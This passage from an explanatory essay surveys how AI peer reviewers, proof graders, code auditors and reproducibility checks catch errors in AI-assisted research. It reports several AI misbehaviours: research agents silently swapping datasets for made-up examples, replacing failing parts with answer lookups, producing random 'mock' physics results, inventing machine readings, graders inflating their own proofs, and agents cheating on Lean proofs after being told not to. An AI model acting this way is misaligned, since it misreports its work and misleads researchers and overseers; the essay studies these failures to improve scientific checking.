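The general errors are most similar to those in Dycke and Gurevych's study, because they include results that don't match the methods and abstracts that contradict the paper. GPT-5.5 found most of them, which suggests that current models are much better at checking whether a paper is internally consistent. But Zubeldia and colleagues counted an error as found if the review mentioned it, while Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole. These measures can give different results, because a reviewer can mention a fault and still recommend the paper.

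Misreported citations were the hardest errors to find in the astrophysics papers. A reviewer who has not opened the cited paper sees only a plausible sentence, as a reader of ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem" would have. Skepthical did best at finding them because it always looked at the source. It had no lead on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

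Detailed instructions helped the weaker models. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini found 12% of the astrophysics errors and Claude 37%, both well below their scores in the table, while GPT-5.5 roughly matched its score. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a similar effect in two older open models, which found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when they reviewed normally and 22.2% when one extra sentence told them to verify the paper. Human reviewers also seem to find more when they have specific questions to answer.

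A model trained on reviews can learn what a review sounds like without learning to find errors. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of Zubeldia's errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. One of them had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews.

A reviewer could also find many errors by objecting to everything, so false alarms matter. Zubeldia and colleagues checked each reviewer's definite objections to the unaltered papers and reported false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. Even a low rate can add up over a long review. If a review makes ten objections, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, it has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false objection.

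### Errors that leave no contradiction

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, in areas such as statistics, study design and causal inference. Some were wrong statements, and others were gaps where he had deleted something a reader would need. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

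All seven errors that no system found were deletions. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and the details of their pre-registration, a plan filed before the study. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. The paper remains as consistent as before because a deletion like this leaves nothing for the rest of the text to contradict, so a reviewer can find the gap only by knowing what such a paper should contain.

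The combined result also shows that the systems tend to miss many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the three best systems together would have left about four errors and all eleven would have left none, but seven remained. A second or third reviewer still helps a good deal, though a tenth does little to catch the errors that all of them tend to miss.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. The systems that caught more errors generally commented more. But the number of comments doesn't fully explain how many errors a system caught, because GPT-5.5 made 704 comments with its extended reasoning turned off and caught only 66 errors.

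### When a reviewer notices but does not object

AI reviewers' scores can be unreliable even when their comments are useful. In Alharbi's study, two models reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 and gave every group of papers, including the rejected ones, an average score between 7.0 and 8.1. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues report that AI reviewers often gave fabricated papers acceptable scores, sometimes even after raising a concern about the papers' integrity. Rewording a paper without altering its content also changed its scores.

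An editor who uses an AI reviewer would therefore do better to check its specific objections than to rely on its verdict.

### The same papers, reviewed by people and by AI

The BMJ's reviewers found fewer than a third of the major errors planted in the first test paper they reviewed, while GPT-5.5 found most of the errors in the newer tests. These figures can't show which kind of reviewer is better, because the papers and errors were different. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers on the same manuscripts.

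The study used 82 papers that later appeared in Nature and its sister journals, along with their original human reviews. Three AI reviewers read the submitted version of each paper and could search the web and open any accompanying code. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

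| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant. The comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because they were limited to five criticisms per paper and could leave out trivial ones, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim, Yoon and colleagues instead regard this limit as a stricter test for AI.

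AI reviewers catch things that people miss. In 26% of their criticisms, they raised a point that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of these new points correct. But the three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms in the human reviews, even though they commented on the same parts of the paper 83% of the time.

The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one of a journal's three reviewers with an AI system would lose little variety, but replacing all three would lose a lot. The AI reviewers also shared several weaknesses, such as lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of long supplementary files and exaggerating minor faults.

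Since every paper in the study was eventually published, the results show how useful the criticisms were, not whether the reviewers would have stopped an unsound paper.

### Grading proofs

An AI reviewer of a proof has the narrower job of deciding whether the argument works. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic grader built at Google for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a correct solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average grades for 14 public models had a correlation with those of human experts of 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87.

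These figures are less reassuring than they seem for someone checking a single proof. Each average covers 30 problems, so mistakes on individual proofs largely cancel out. If a grader's errors are independent and typically about 2 points out of 7, its average over 30 proofs will be off by only about 0.4 points. A constant bias also doesn't affect correlation, so a grader that gave every system one point too many could still have a correlation of 1.

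Luong and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 individual proofs without giving them a correct solution or guidelines. The models had to sort each proof into one of four categories, from correct to incorrect. The best model chose the same category as the experts 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. This test is closer to reading a proof of a new theorem, since there may be no other solution to compare it with.

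For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. The paper introduces ProofGrader, which gives OpenAI's o3 model a correct solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median grade. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When ProofGrader chose among 16 attempts at each problem, experts' grades for its picks averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have averaged.

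ProofGrader's serious mistakes included grading too leniently and too harshly. It sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that used a sophisticated framework, such as a custom transformation, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. False claims and fatal errors are the faults that a coherent but ungrounded proof is most likely to have, because its elaborate structure can be internally consistent even when a claim is false. ProofGrader was too harsh when, for example, it penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof or deducted points twice for the same flaw.

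o3 graded bad proofs more leniently when it wasn't given the correct solution and marking scheme. Without them, it scored proofs that experts had graded 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too high. It apparently had difficulty telling real progress from the appearance of it when it had nothing to compare a proof with.

Some models also favoured their own work. With the same solutions and marking schemes, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but was almost unbiased on o3's proofs. DeepSeek's R1 model gave its own proofs 0.99 points too many, though it was nearly as generous to Gemini's. o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low. All three were least accurate when grading their own proofs. This is a particular risk for AI research systems in which one model writes a paper and also decides whether it is good enough.

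### When experts check the AI judge

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two experts from the research team check the errors that an AI judge reported. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, 1,395 in total. The judge flagged 29 of them as wrong. The experts confirmed 26 of these errors and overturned three.

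All three false alarms involved two propositions about square numbers. The standard English edition of the *Elements* also proves the corresponding facts about cubes, and the judge treated their absence from Claude's proofs as a missing case, even though the propositions as stated did not mention cubes. A reference solution helps a grader recognise bad proofs, but it can also lead the grader to reject good proofs that differ from it.

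On a first, general reading, the judge passed 11 of the 26 real errors as valid. A second check, limited to geometry, caught them by testing whether all the claims about the positions of points, lines and angles could be true together. In these errors, each step looks sound, but the steps assume arrangements that cannot all exist in one figure.

This judge is usually right when it reports an error, but a pass is harder to interpret. The researchers had told it to presume that a proof was valid unless it had one of a few specific defects, which reduces false alarms but may let errors through. The experts checked only 18 of the proofs it had passed and found no errors. All 18 came from a group of 371 that took a different route from the standard one. Even if 15% of the 371 were wrong, a random sample of 18 would contain no wrong proofs about one time in twenty, so the judge might have missed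 anywhere from zero to dozens of errors.

The judge found no errors in Claude Fable 5.1's and GPT-6 Astra's proofs of the same propositions. These newer models may well have made none, but the experts reviewed only Opus's proofs.

### How cheap papers and cheap reviews could reinforce each other

AI reviewers cost very little; Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for reviews by GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues use game theory to examine what could happen when both papers and reviews become cheap to produce.

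In their model, authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, which aims to please reviewers, and *exploratory* research, which takes more effort and may not be recognised. Reviewers choose between *careful* assessment and *proxy* assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxies.

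An author's extra payoff from acceptance-oriented research is

Dₐ(y) = α + βy.

Here α is the payoff difference when every review is careful. It equals the cost saved, plus the value of an acceptance times the difference in the chance of acceptance. The term βy is the further advantage that acceptance-oriented work gains as proxy reviews become more common.

A reviewer's extra payoff from proxy assessment is

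Dᵣ(x) = γ + κx.

Here γ is the value of the time saved when all research is exploratory, minus the reviewer's loss from lower accuracy and any other drawback of a proxy review. The term κx is the further saving as acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload.

In each group, the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. Two stable outcomes exist if β and κ are positive and

α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ.

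Authors do better by exploring when all reviews are careful, and by doing acceptance-oriented work when all reviews use proxies. Reviewers do better by checking carefully when all authors explore, and by using proxies when none do. The community ends up with either exploration and careful reviews or acceptance-oriented papers and proxy reviews, depending on where it starts and how fast each group adapts. In the second outcome, an author who starts exploring alone will lose acceptances, and a reviewer who starts checking carefully will lose time.

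Liu and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. An acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, while acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1 and exploratory work subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers swap these rates. This gives α = −0.1 and β = 0.4, so authors prefer acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews use proxies. With γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, reviewers prefer proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

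Both outcomes lead to the same 65% acceptance rate, so no one could tell from publication counts which one a field was in. If a published paper written to get accepted has 60% of the scientific value of a published exploratory one, the second outcome produces 40% less value. A journal using audits alone would have to arrange careful reviews for more than 75% of submissions to guarantee escaping that outcome.

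Faster writing can also remove the incentive to explore that careful reviewing creates. When every reviewer is careful, an acceptance-oriented paper earns its author 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 on average, and an exploratory paper earns 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. But if authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time of one exploratory paper, the two together earn 0.70, and authors no longer do better by exploring.

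The model shows that such a trap is possible, not that science is in one or heading for one. Liu and colleagues did not fit it to data, and its units of time don't correspond to months or years. The conclusion that the second outcome is worse also depends on how much the papers are assumed to be worth. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 20% more than exploratory ones, everyone would still behave the same way, but the second outcome would be better.

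The two quantities that most need measuring are β, how much proxy reviews change which papers get accepted, and κ, how much a heavier workload pushes reviewers towards proxies. AI reviewers could affect both. If editors accept AI reviewers' scores without checking them, proxy assessment becomes easier. But AI reviewers could also make careful assessment easier by finding real errors that an expert can quickly confirm. κ could then fall to zero, which would break the cycle.

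## Which checks on an empirical paper do not depend on how it reads?

Most of the AI reviewers in these tests had little information beyond the manuscript and the published literature. But an AI research system also leaves a run record, the code and logs of what it did, which anyone with access can compare with the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much this helps. They gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, the artificial research task of finding a method to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Because the researchers had built the datasets, they knew what honest results could look like.

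### Four faults that a paper can hide

They looked for four faults:

- *Poor choice of benchmark*: the system tests its method on datasets that are easy rather than suitable.
- *Data leakage*: information from the test data gets into the training.
- *Metric misuse*: the system reports whichever measure of success looks best.
- *Post-hoc selection*: the system tries many versions on the test data and reports only the winner.

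The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the best known score on each. 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers withheld the scores. Agent Laboratory had no such preference, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered.

To detect leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method that has never seen those labels can't predict them, so a valid score should not be much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or made-up examples, not because of leakage. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, once to save time, and neither paper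 disclosed it. A reader of such a paper sees a high score on a named dataset, and there may be nothing in the text to contradict it.

The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately picked the more flattering measure of success. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the measure listed first in the instructions, and The AI Scientist-v2 often substituted its own.

Post-hoc selection, or choosing which version of a method to report after seeing the test scores, was a bigger problem. Researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues showed each system's selection step five versions of an experiment, ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst version in 200 trials. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation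 results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 chose that version 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. A paper that reports only the chosen version will tend to overstate how well the method works, because part of that version's high test score is luck.

### What an auditor gains from the run record

For each fault, Luo and colleagues collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. An AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for that fault, once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code. The table shows how often it flagged faulty projects (true positives) and sound ones (false positives).

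| Fault | Paper alone: true positives | Paper alone: false positives | With logs and code: true positives | With logs and code: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor classified 51.4% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance. With logs and code, it classified 74.0% correctly.

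Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper has one of these faults. If the auditor has read only the paper, a flag raises that chance to 0.470 / (0.470 + 0.443), or 51%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 49%, so the editor learns almost nothing. If the auditor has also read the run record, a flag raises the chance to 72% and the absence of a flag lowers it to 24%.

That is a real improvement, but a flag doesn't prove that a paper has the fault. If one paper in ten has it, a flag based on the run record raises the chance to only 22%, so more than three in four flags are false alarms. Someone still has to check the line of code that the auditor objected to.

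Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind current models, and a better auditor would probably find more faults using the logs, but it is less clear that it would find many more from the paper alone. If a system swaps its dataset and the paper doesn't mention it, even a very capable reader would have little evidence of the swap, except perhaps a score that looks too good. The auditor also had rules describing each fault, so the results don't show how well it would find faults it hadn't been told to look for.

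### When all the files agree

Luo and colleagues planted data leakage by changing the code and then editing the logs to match. Someone who wanted to hide a fault could edit logs too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026) tested what happens when the report, the results and the log all contain the same false number.

Dong, an independent researcher, used an auditing system called CrossAudit. In this system, ordinary software checks anything a fixed rule can settle, such as whether each number in a report matches the line of the file it cites. A language model, from a different company than the model that did the work, then reads everything and raises objections. Dong registered the hypotheses and methods of three studies, on results, code and data, before running them.

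The study of results began with 74 correct programs for scientific calculations, each with a log of its output, a results file and a short report. Dong made a faulty copy of every set. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong answer, which was either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

The software flagged all 49 inconsistent sets and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. In the fabrications, it traced every number to its source, but the source was also false. Tracing a number to a log therefore still tests internal consistency, but across a whole folder instead of a single text. It helps catch careless errors but is weak against an author who controls all the files.

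The language model flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 objections rested on faulty calculations, so it had a good reason in 21 cases. The programs were small enough for a model to work out their output without running them, which it could not do for an experiment that takes a week on a large computer.

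Running the programs again is a more general way to expose a false log, since the new output won't match it. But the comparison needs a tolerance, because a re-run can differ slightly even from an accurate log. Dong's re-runs missed four faults in which the correct and false outputs were both close to zero.

The model auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that Dong had meant to be correct. In eight of these, it found a real defect that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit label. Anyone measuring false alarms therefore has to check each flag, or they may count their own mistakes as the auditor's errors.

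CrossAudit issues a receipt that identifies the exact version of the files it audited, so a later reader can tell if someone has changed them. But a receipt can't show that a log was genuine when the auditor received it. To establish that, someone other than the author has to keep the log. For example, a conference that runs the code on its own computers has a record that the author can't rewrite.

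### Reading code and data

The study of scientific code shows how much an auditor's flags depend on its instructions. Dong used programs written by a small Claude model, each carrying out one step of a larger problem. Of these, 81 failed numerical tests written by scientists and 150 passed. The auditor read each program eight times, and Dong counted a program as flagged if it found a serious fault in any reading.

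| Instructions and number of readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem as the task, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| One step as the task, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| One step as the task, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |

With the first set of instructions, the auditor sometimes flagged a correct step for not solving the whole problem. The programs were identical in all three rows, so a claim that an auditor "catches 88% of faults" means little without its false-positive rate and its instructions. Repeated readings catch more faults but make each flag weaker evidence. According to an expert review that Dong cites, some of the scientists' tests were wrong, so some of the "faulty" programs may have been correct.

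For the study of data, Dong cut four published tables from the physical sciences into 280 pieces of 120 rows. Each piece came with a description of its columns and units, and half contained a planted fault. Software that checked the tables against the descriptions flagged 92 of the 140 faulty pieces and none of the clean ones. The model auditor flagged 65 faulty pieces and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112, because each caught faults that the other missed. The model flagged one piece on the grounds that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The planted fault was apparently an average recorded in another unit.

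The model flagged none of the 20 pieces with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can find. It also flagged none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the column of outcomes. Every value in a shuffled column is genuine but in the wrong row, so a reader who looks at one row at a time sees nothing wrong.

Dong also had the small Claude model audit the data. It flagged 67 of the 140 clean pieces. In at least 48 of them, it made a false claim about the file, such as a wrong number of rows.

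Dong planted the faults in the results and data, and the files were small. Models rather than people judged whether each objection was sound, so the share of sound objections is less certain than the counts of flags.

### Running the code again

A conference called STAI-X tried to reproduce every paper it had accepted in 2026. Yukun Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe how it worked:

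1. The authors filled in a checklist. For each table and figure, they named the script that produces it, the expected output and running time, and anything that would prevent a full reproduction.
2. An AI agent read the code, ran it where it could, and compared the output with the paper.
3. People reviewed the agent's complaints and sent the justified ones to the authors.
4. The authors explained or repaired the problem, the agent checked again, and people decided whether to close the matter.

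The agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers and succeeded with only 48. However, 68 of the 85 failures required no action from the authors. A run can fail without the paper being wrong, because the data are private or the full experiment takes more computing time than the conference can provide. Three of the 48 successes still needed a repair or an explanation. The authors therefore had to fix or explain something after 20% of the failed checks and 6% of the successful ones. A failed run is a reason to ask the authors a question, but not to reject their paper.

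Yukun Dong and colleagues point out that a script may run successfully and recreate a table by reading numbers that the authors saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. Such a script will match the paper even if somebody typed those numbers in by hand.

The authors' replies helped settle all 20 complaints, although in some cases nobody could confirm the full result. The checklist creates a risk by letting the authors tell the auditor what to expect. In an earlier test of a different checklist tool, which judged manuscripts without running code, rewriting the authors' explanations led to more favourable evaluations of unchanged papers.

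Auditors make mistakes too. The organisers of another reproduction project had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong because they had compared running times in different units. In a test on social science papers, AI agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper when they couldn't reproduce the result because materials were missing. Such an audit report is coherent but ungrounded, like the papers it is meant to catch.

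Writing new code from a paper's description is a stricter test than running the authors' code, because the new code won't repeat their mistakes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this for 48 social science papers. With the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. People had already confirmed that the papers were reproducible, so most of the mismatches probably came from the agents' work or from vague descriptions. An editor who treated each mismatch as an error in the paper would wrongly blame many authors.

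Re-running a paper's code can't detect a bad design. The code behind The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper, with its overlapping training and test data, would produce the same misleading scores every time. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes AI research agents that quietly shrank datasets, cut training short, or replaced a part that had failed to learn with a function that looked up the answer. In all these cases the code runs, and the numbers may match the paper exactly. An auditor has to compare what the code does with the paper's description of it.

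Developers can make that comparison easier. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes a research system that records the evidence for its claims as it works, so an auditor can trace each claim to the code or source behind it. But Zhaohe Dong's study of results shows that a complete chain of evidence can still end in a false log.

### Auditing a conference of AI authors

In October 2025, researchers held Agents4Science, a conference at which AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Software searched the web for every reference, and 142 of the submissions (56%) had at least one that it couldn't find. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but the share is far higher than the biomedical audit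 found in published papers.

The organisers also had an AI agent audit the code and listed the results on the conference website, in Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*. One submission was about using language models to discover new catalysts. It was supposed to test the candidates with density functional theory, a standard way to calculate a material's properties from quantum mechanics. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), the code did no such calculation and instead produced the energy needed to form each material by adding a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to −0.5. A comment in the code called these mock results. The submission also included ready-made files of results that its code could not reproduce, and the auditor rated the risk as critical.

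A table of such energies would look normal in a paper, because whoever wrote the code chose a plausible range. Whether or not the code was meant to deceive, anyone who opens the file can tell from one line, without knowing much chemistry, that the energies come from a random number generator and not a physics calculation.

Another audit shows why someone should check the auditor's objections. The submission described BadScientist, a system that writes fake papers to test whether AI reviewers accept them. The audit report on BadScientist (2025) rated the risk as high, mainly because all the results were on an external website and the submission contained no code to calculate its statistics. Those complaints were fair, but the auditor, Claude Code, also listed as critical that the code used models called "gpt-5" and "o3", which it said did not exist. Both models existed, and GPT-5 was one of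 the conference's own reviewers. The auditor seems to have relied on its training data instead of looking the names up.

### Asking the authors

An editor can also question the people whose names are on a paper. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the study with Luo, is one of the chief editors of Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The journal now rejects about 53% of submissions without sending them to reviewers, up from about 6% in 2023. In August 2026, Shah picked ten papers due to be rejected this way and invited their authors to talk to him first. Jiqizhixin, a Chinese technology outlet, based its report *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) on his post about it on the journal's blog.

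One paper was withdrawn by its authors, another author was too busy, and a third did not turn up to the meeting. In interviews about the other seven papers, Shah asked the authors basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and detailed ones about the mathematics and the experimental design.

| Outcome of the interview | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered every question | 1 |
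| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

Two of the three authors in the last group seemed to understand almost nothing in their own papers. The third could not find support in the paper for several key results in its abstract. For two papers, authors who had failed to answer basic questions later sent written answers, which a detection program classified as entirely AI-written. Another author, explaining how he had analysed his data, unwittingly described p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

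The author who answered every question had made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. So the interview tests whether an author understands the work, not whether the work is right. A sound paper could also fail the interview if an AI system did the research and the human author can't explain it. A journal might reasonably reject such a paper anyway, since nobody could answer for it or correct it.

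The sample is weak evidence about submissions in general, because Shah chose the papers informally from a group that the journal already considered bad and did no comparison interviews with people who had written good papers. One of his aims was to find out whether the journal was rejecting the right papers, and the interviews made the journal more confident that it was. They took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, or about three hours each, which is too slow for a journal whose submissions have tripled in a year.

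Shah and three colleagues have since tested greCAPTCHA, an automatically generated exam that a paper's author takes under supervision. Thirty-one researchers each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions did little to distinguish the two groups, because people could find the answers in the paper. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end before the exam, but scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own.

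According to Jiqizhixin, the exam's error rate was at best about 20%, so it might fail one in five authors who know their papers. If it also passes one in five who don't, and one author in ten doesn't know their paper, then 69% of the authors who fail would know their papers. Participants also complained that the marking was rigid and that the exam asked about work their co-authors had done. A failed exam could be a reason to interview an author, but not to reject a paper.

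### Which claims to check

These checks take time, so a reviewer has to choose which claims to check. Suppose a paper makes 40 claims, two of which are false, and a reviewer has time to check five. If they choose at random, the chance of missing both false claims is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or 76%.

Suppose the paper's main conclusion depends on eight of the claims, and both false ones are among them. A reviewer who checks five of the eight misses both false claims only if they are among the three unchecked. The chance of that is (3 × 2) / (8 × 7), or 11%, so the reviewer finds at least one 89% of the time. Someone choosing at random from all 40 claims would have to check 27 to do as well.

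If only one of the two false claims is among the eight, the chance of finding it falls to 63%. If neither is, the chance is zero, but then the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

A reviewer can choose the eight claims by asking whether the paper's conclusion would still hold if a given claim were false. The workshop paper concluded that its penalty did not significantly help the networks. That conclusion depends on the test combinations being new and on the code applying the penalty to what the paper described. The paper was wrong or misleading on both points, and a reviewer who had the code could have checked them without reading the rest of the code. The paper also miscredited the LSTM, but that error did not affect its conclusion.

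Authors who know which claims reviewers will check can take more care with those claims and less with others. This is mostly good, as long as reviewers choose the claims themselves. If authors supply the list, as they partly did at STAI-X, a reviewer should add at least one check that the authors did not suggest.

### Checks that begin before or after the paper

For a *registered report*, a journal reviews the research plan before anyone collects data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Henderson, Simons and Barr used this format for their study of repeated statements. The authors can't present a chance finding as the one they were looking for, and they have less reason to try many analyses. This removes some of the after-the-fact coherence that Medawar complained about.

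Registering a study plan with a journal before collecting data works best when the collection is slow and public, as in a clinical trial. An AI research system can finish a computer experiment before its owner writes to the journal, then submit a plan for an experiment that has already succeeded. Registration also doesn't stop someone from inventing the data afterwards.

In an *independent replication*, other people repeat the study and collect new data. Nothing in the original authors' text, code or logs can affect the new measurements. As an invented example, suppose a replication finds a real effect 80% of the time, and finds a nonexistent one by chance 2.5% of the time. If the effect had a 50% chance of being real before the replication, a successful replication raises that to 97% and a failed one lowers it to 17%. No other check gives such strong evidence, but a replication can cost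 as much as the original study.

The table compares the six main checks.

| Check | What it tests | Cost | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | Whether the code produces the reported numbers | From minutes to more computing time than a conference can afford | A bad design, a swapped dataset, or a script that only reads saved numbers |
| Inspecting the raw data | Whether the data exist, match their description and obey basic rules | Little with software, but hours for a specialist | Carefully invented data, or real data that measure the wrong thing |
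| Looking up references | Whether each source exists and contains the claim | Little to search for a source, more to read the passage | A real source that is itself wrong |
| Questioning the authors | Whether they understand the work and can defend it | About three hours of an editor's time per paper | An honest mistake, or invention by someone who knows the subject |
| Registered report | Whether the authors planned the analysis before they knew the result | An extra round of review and a delay before the study starts | Invented data, or an experiment that somebody ran in secret beforehand |
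| Independent replication | Whether the result appears again in new data | As much as the original study, or more | A design flaw that both studies share, or a coincidence |

Several of these checks can't detect a carefully invented dataset. If a researcher makes one up and analyses it with code that does what the paper says, the code will run, the data will satisfy the rules, the references will exist, and the researcher will be able to answer questions about all of it. Adding more checks of these kinds won't help much. A new experiment would help, as would a record that someone else holds, such as a hospital's list of enrolled patients or a laboratory's booking system.

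Language models have so far usually been less careful than that. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude invented machine readings, and opening the empty data file was enough to expose them without any replication.

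## Does computer checking of proofs settle the matter in mathematics?

Mathematicians can translate a proof into a formal language and have a program check every step, which is a stricter check than any available for an experiment. The quality of the writing doesn't affect the result. But the program checks the formal version of the theorem, which may not match the one in the paper.

### How a proof assistant works

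Programs that check formal proofs, known as proof assistants, have existed since the late 1960s. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, describes Lean, which Leonardo de Moura originally developed to certify that software has no bugs and which many research mathematicians now use. A Lean proof has two parts, and a third piece of software judges them:

1. The *formal statement* expresses the theorem in Lean's language. For example: for every whole number n, if n = 2k for some whole number k, then n² = 2m for some whole number m. In ordinary words, the square of an even number is even.
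2. The *formal proof* gives the steps. Here it says to take m = 2k², since (2k)² = 2(2k²).
3. The *kernel*, a small program, compares each step with a fixed list of logical rules and accepts or rejects it.

Authors can build on definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked in Mathlib, a free library with hundreds of contributors, instead of starting from the axioms. Commands called tactics fill in routine steps. A tactic or a language model may produce a bad step, but Lean's kernel checks their output.

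Lean does not accept an appeal to "standard arguments" as a proof. It would also have rejected the "Quoted Theorem" in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4, because a Lean proof can use a theorem only if it is in the library or the author proves it. An author can mark a gap with the word *sorry*, or add the missing theorem as an axiom, but Lean can list every use of either.

This strictness is useful because AI systems sometimes cheat. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and that 14% cheated after being told not to. According to the article, persuasive wording cannot make a formal proof look correct.

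The checking software can have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits found one that made Lean show a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 used an affected version, 4.32.0. They don't necessarily depend on the bug, and anyone can test this by running them on a corrected version.

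### When the formal statement says something else

Even a perfect kernel does not guarantee *statement fidelity*, which means that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. Two small examples show how they can differ.

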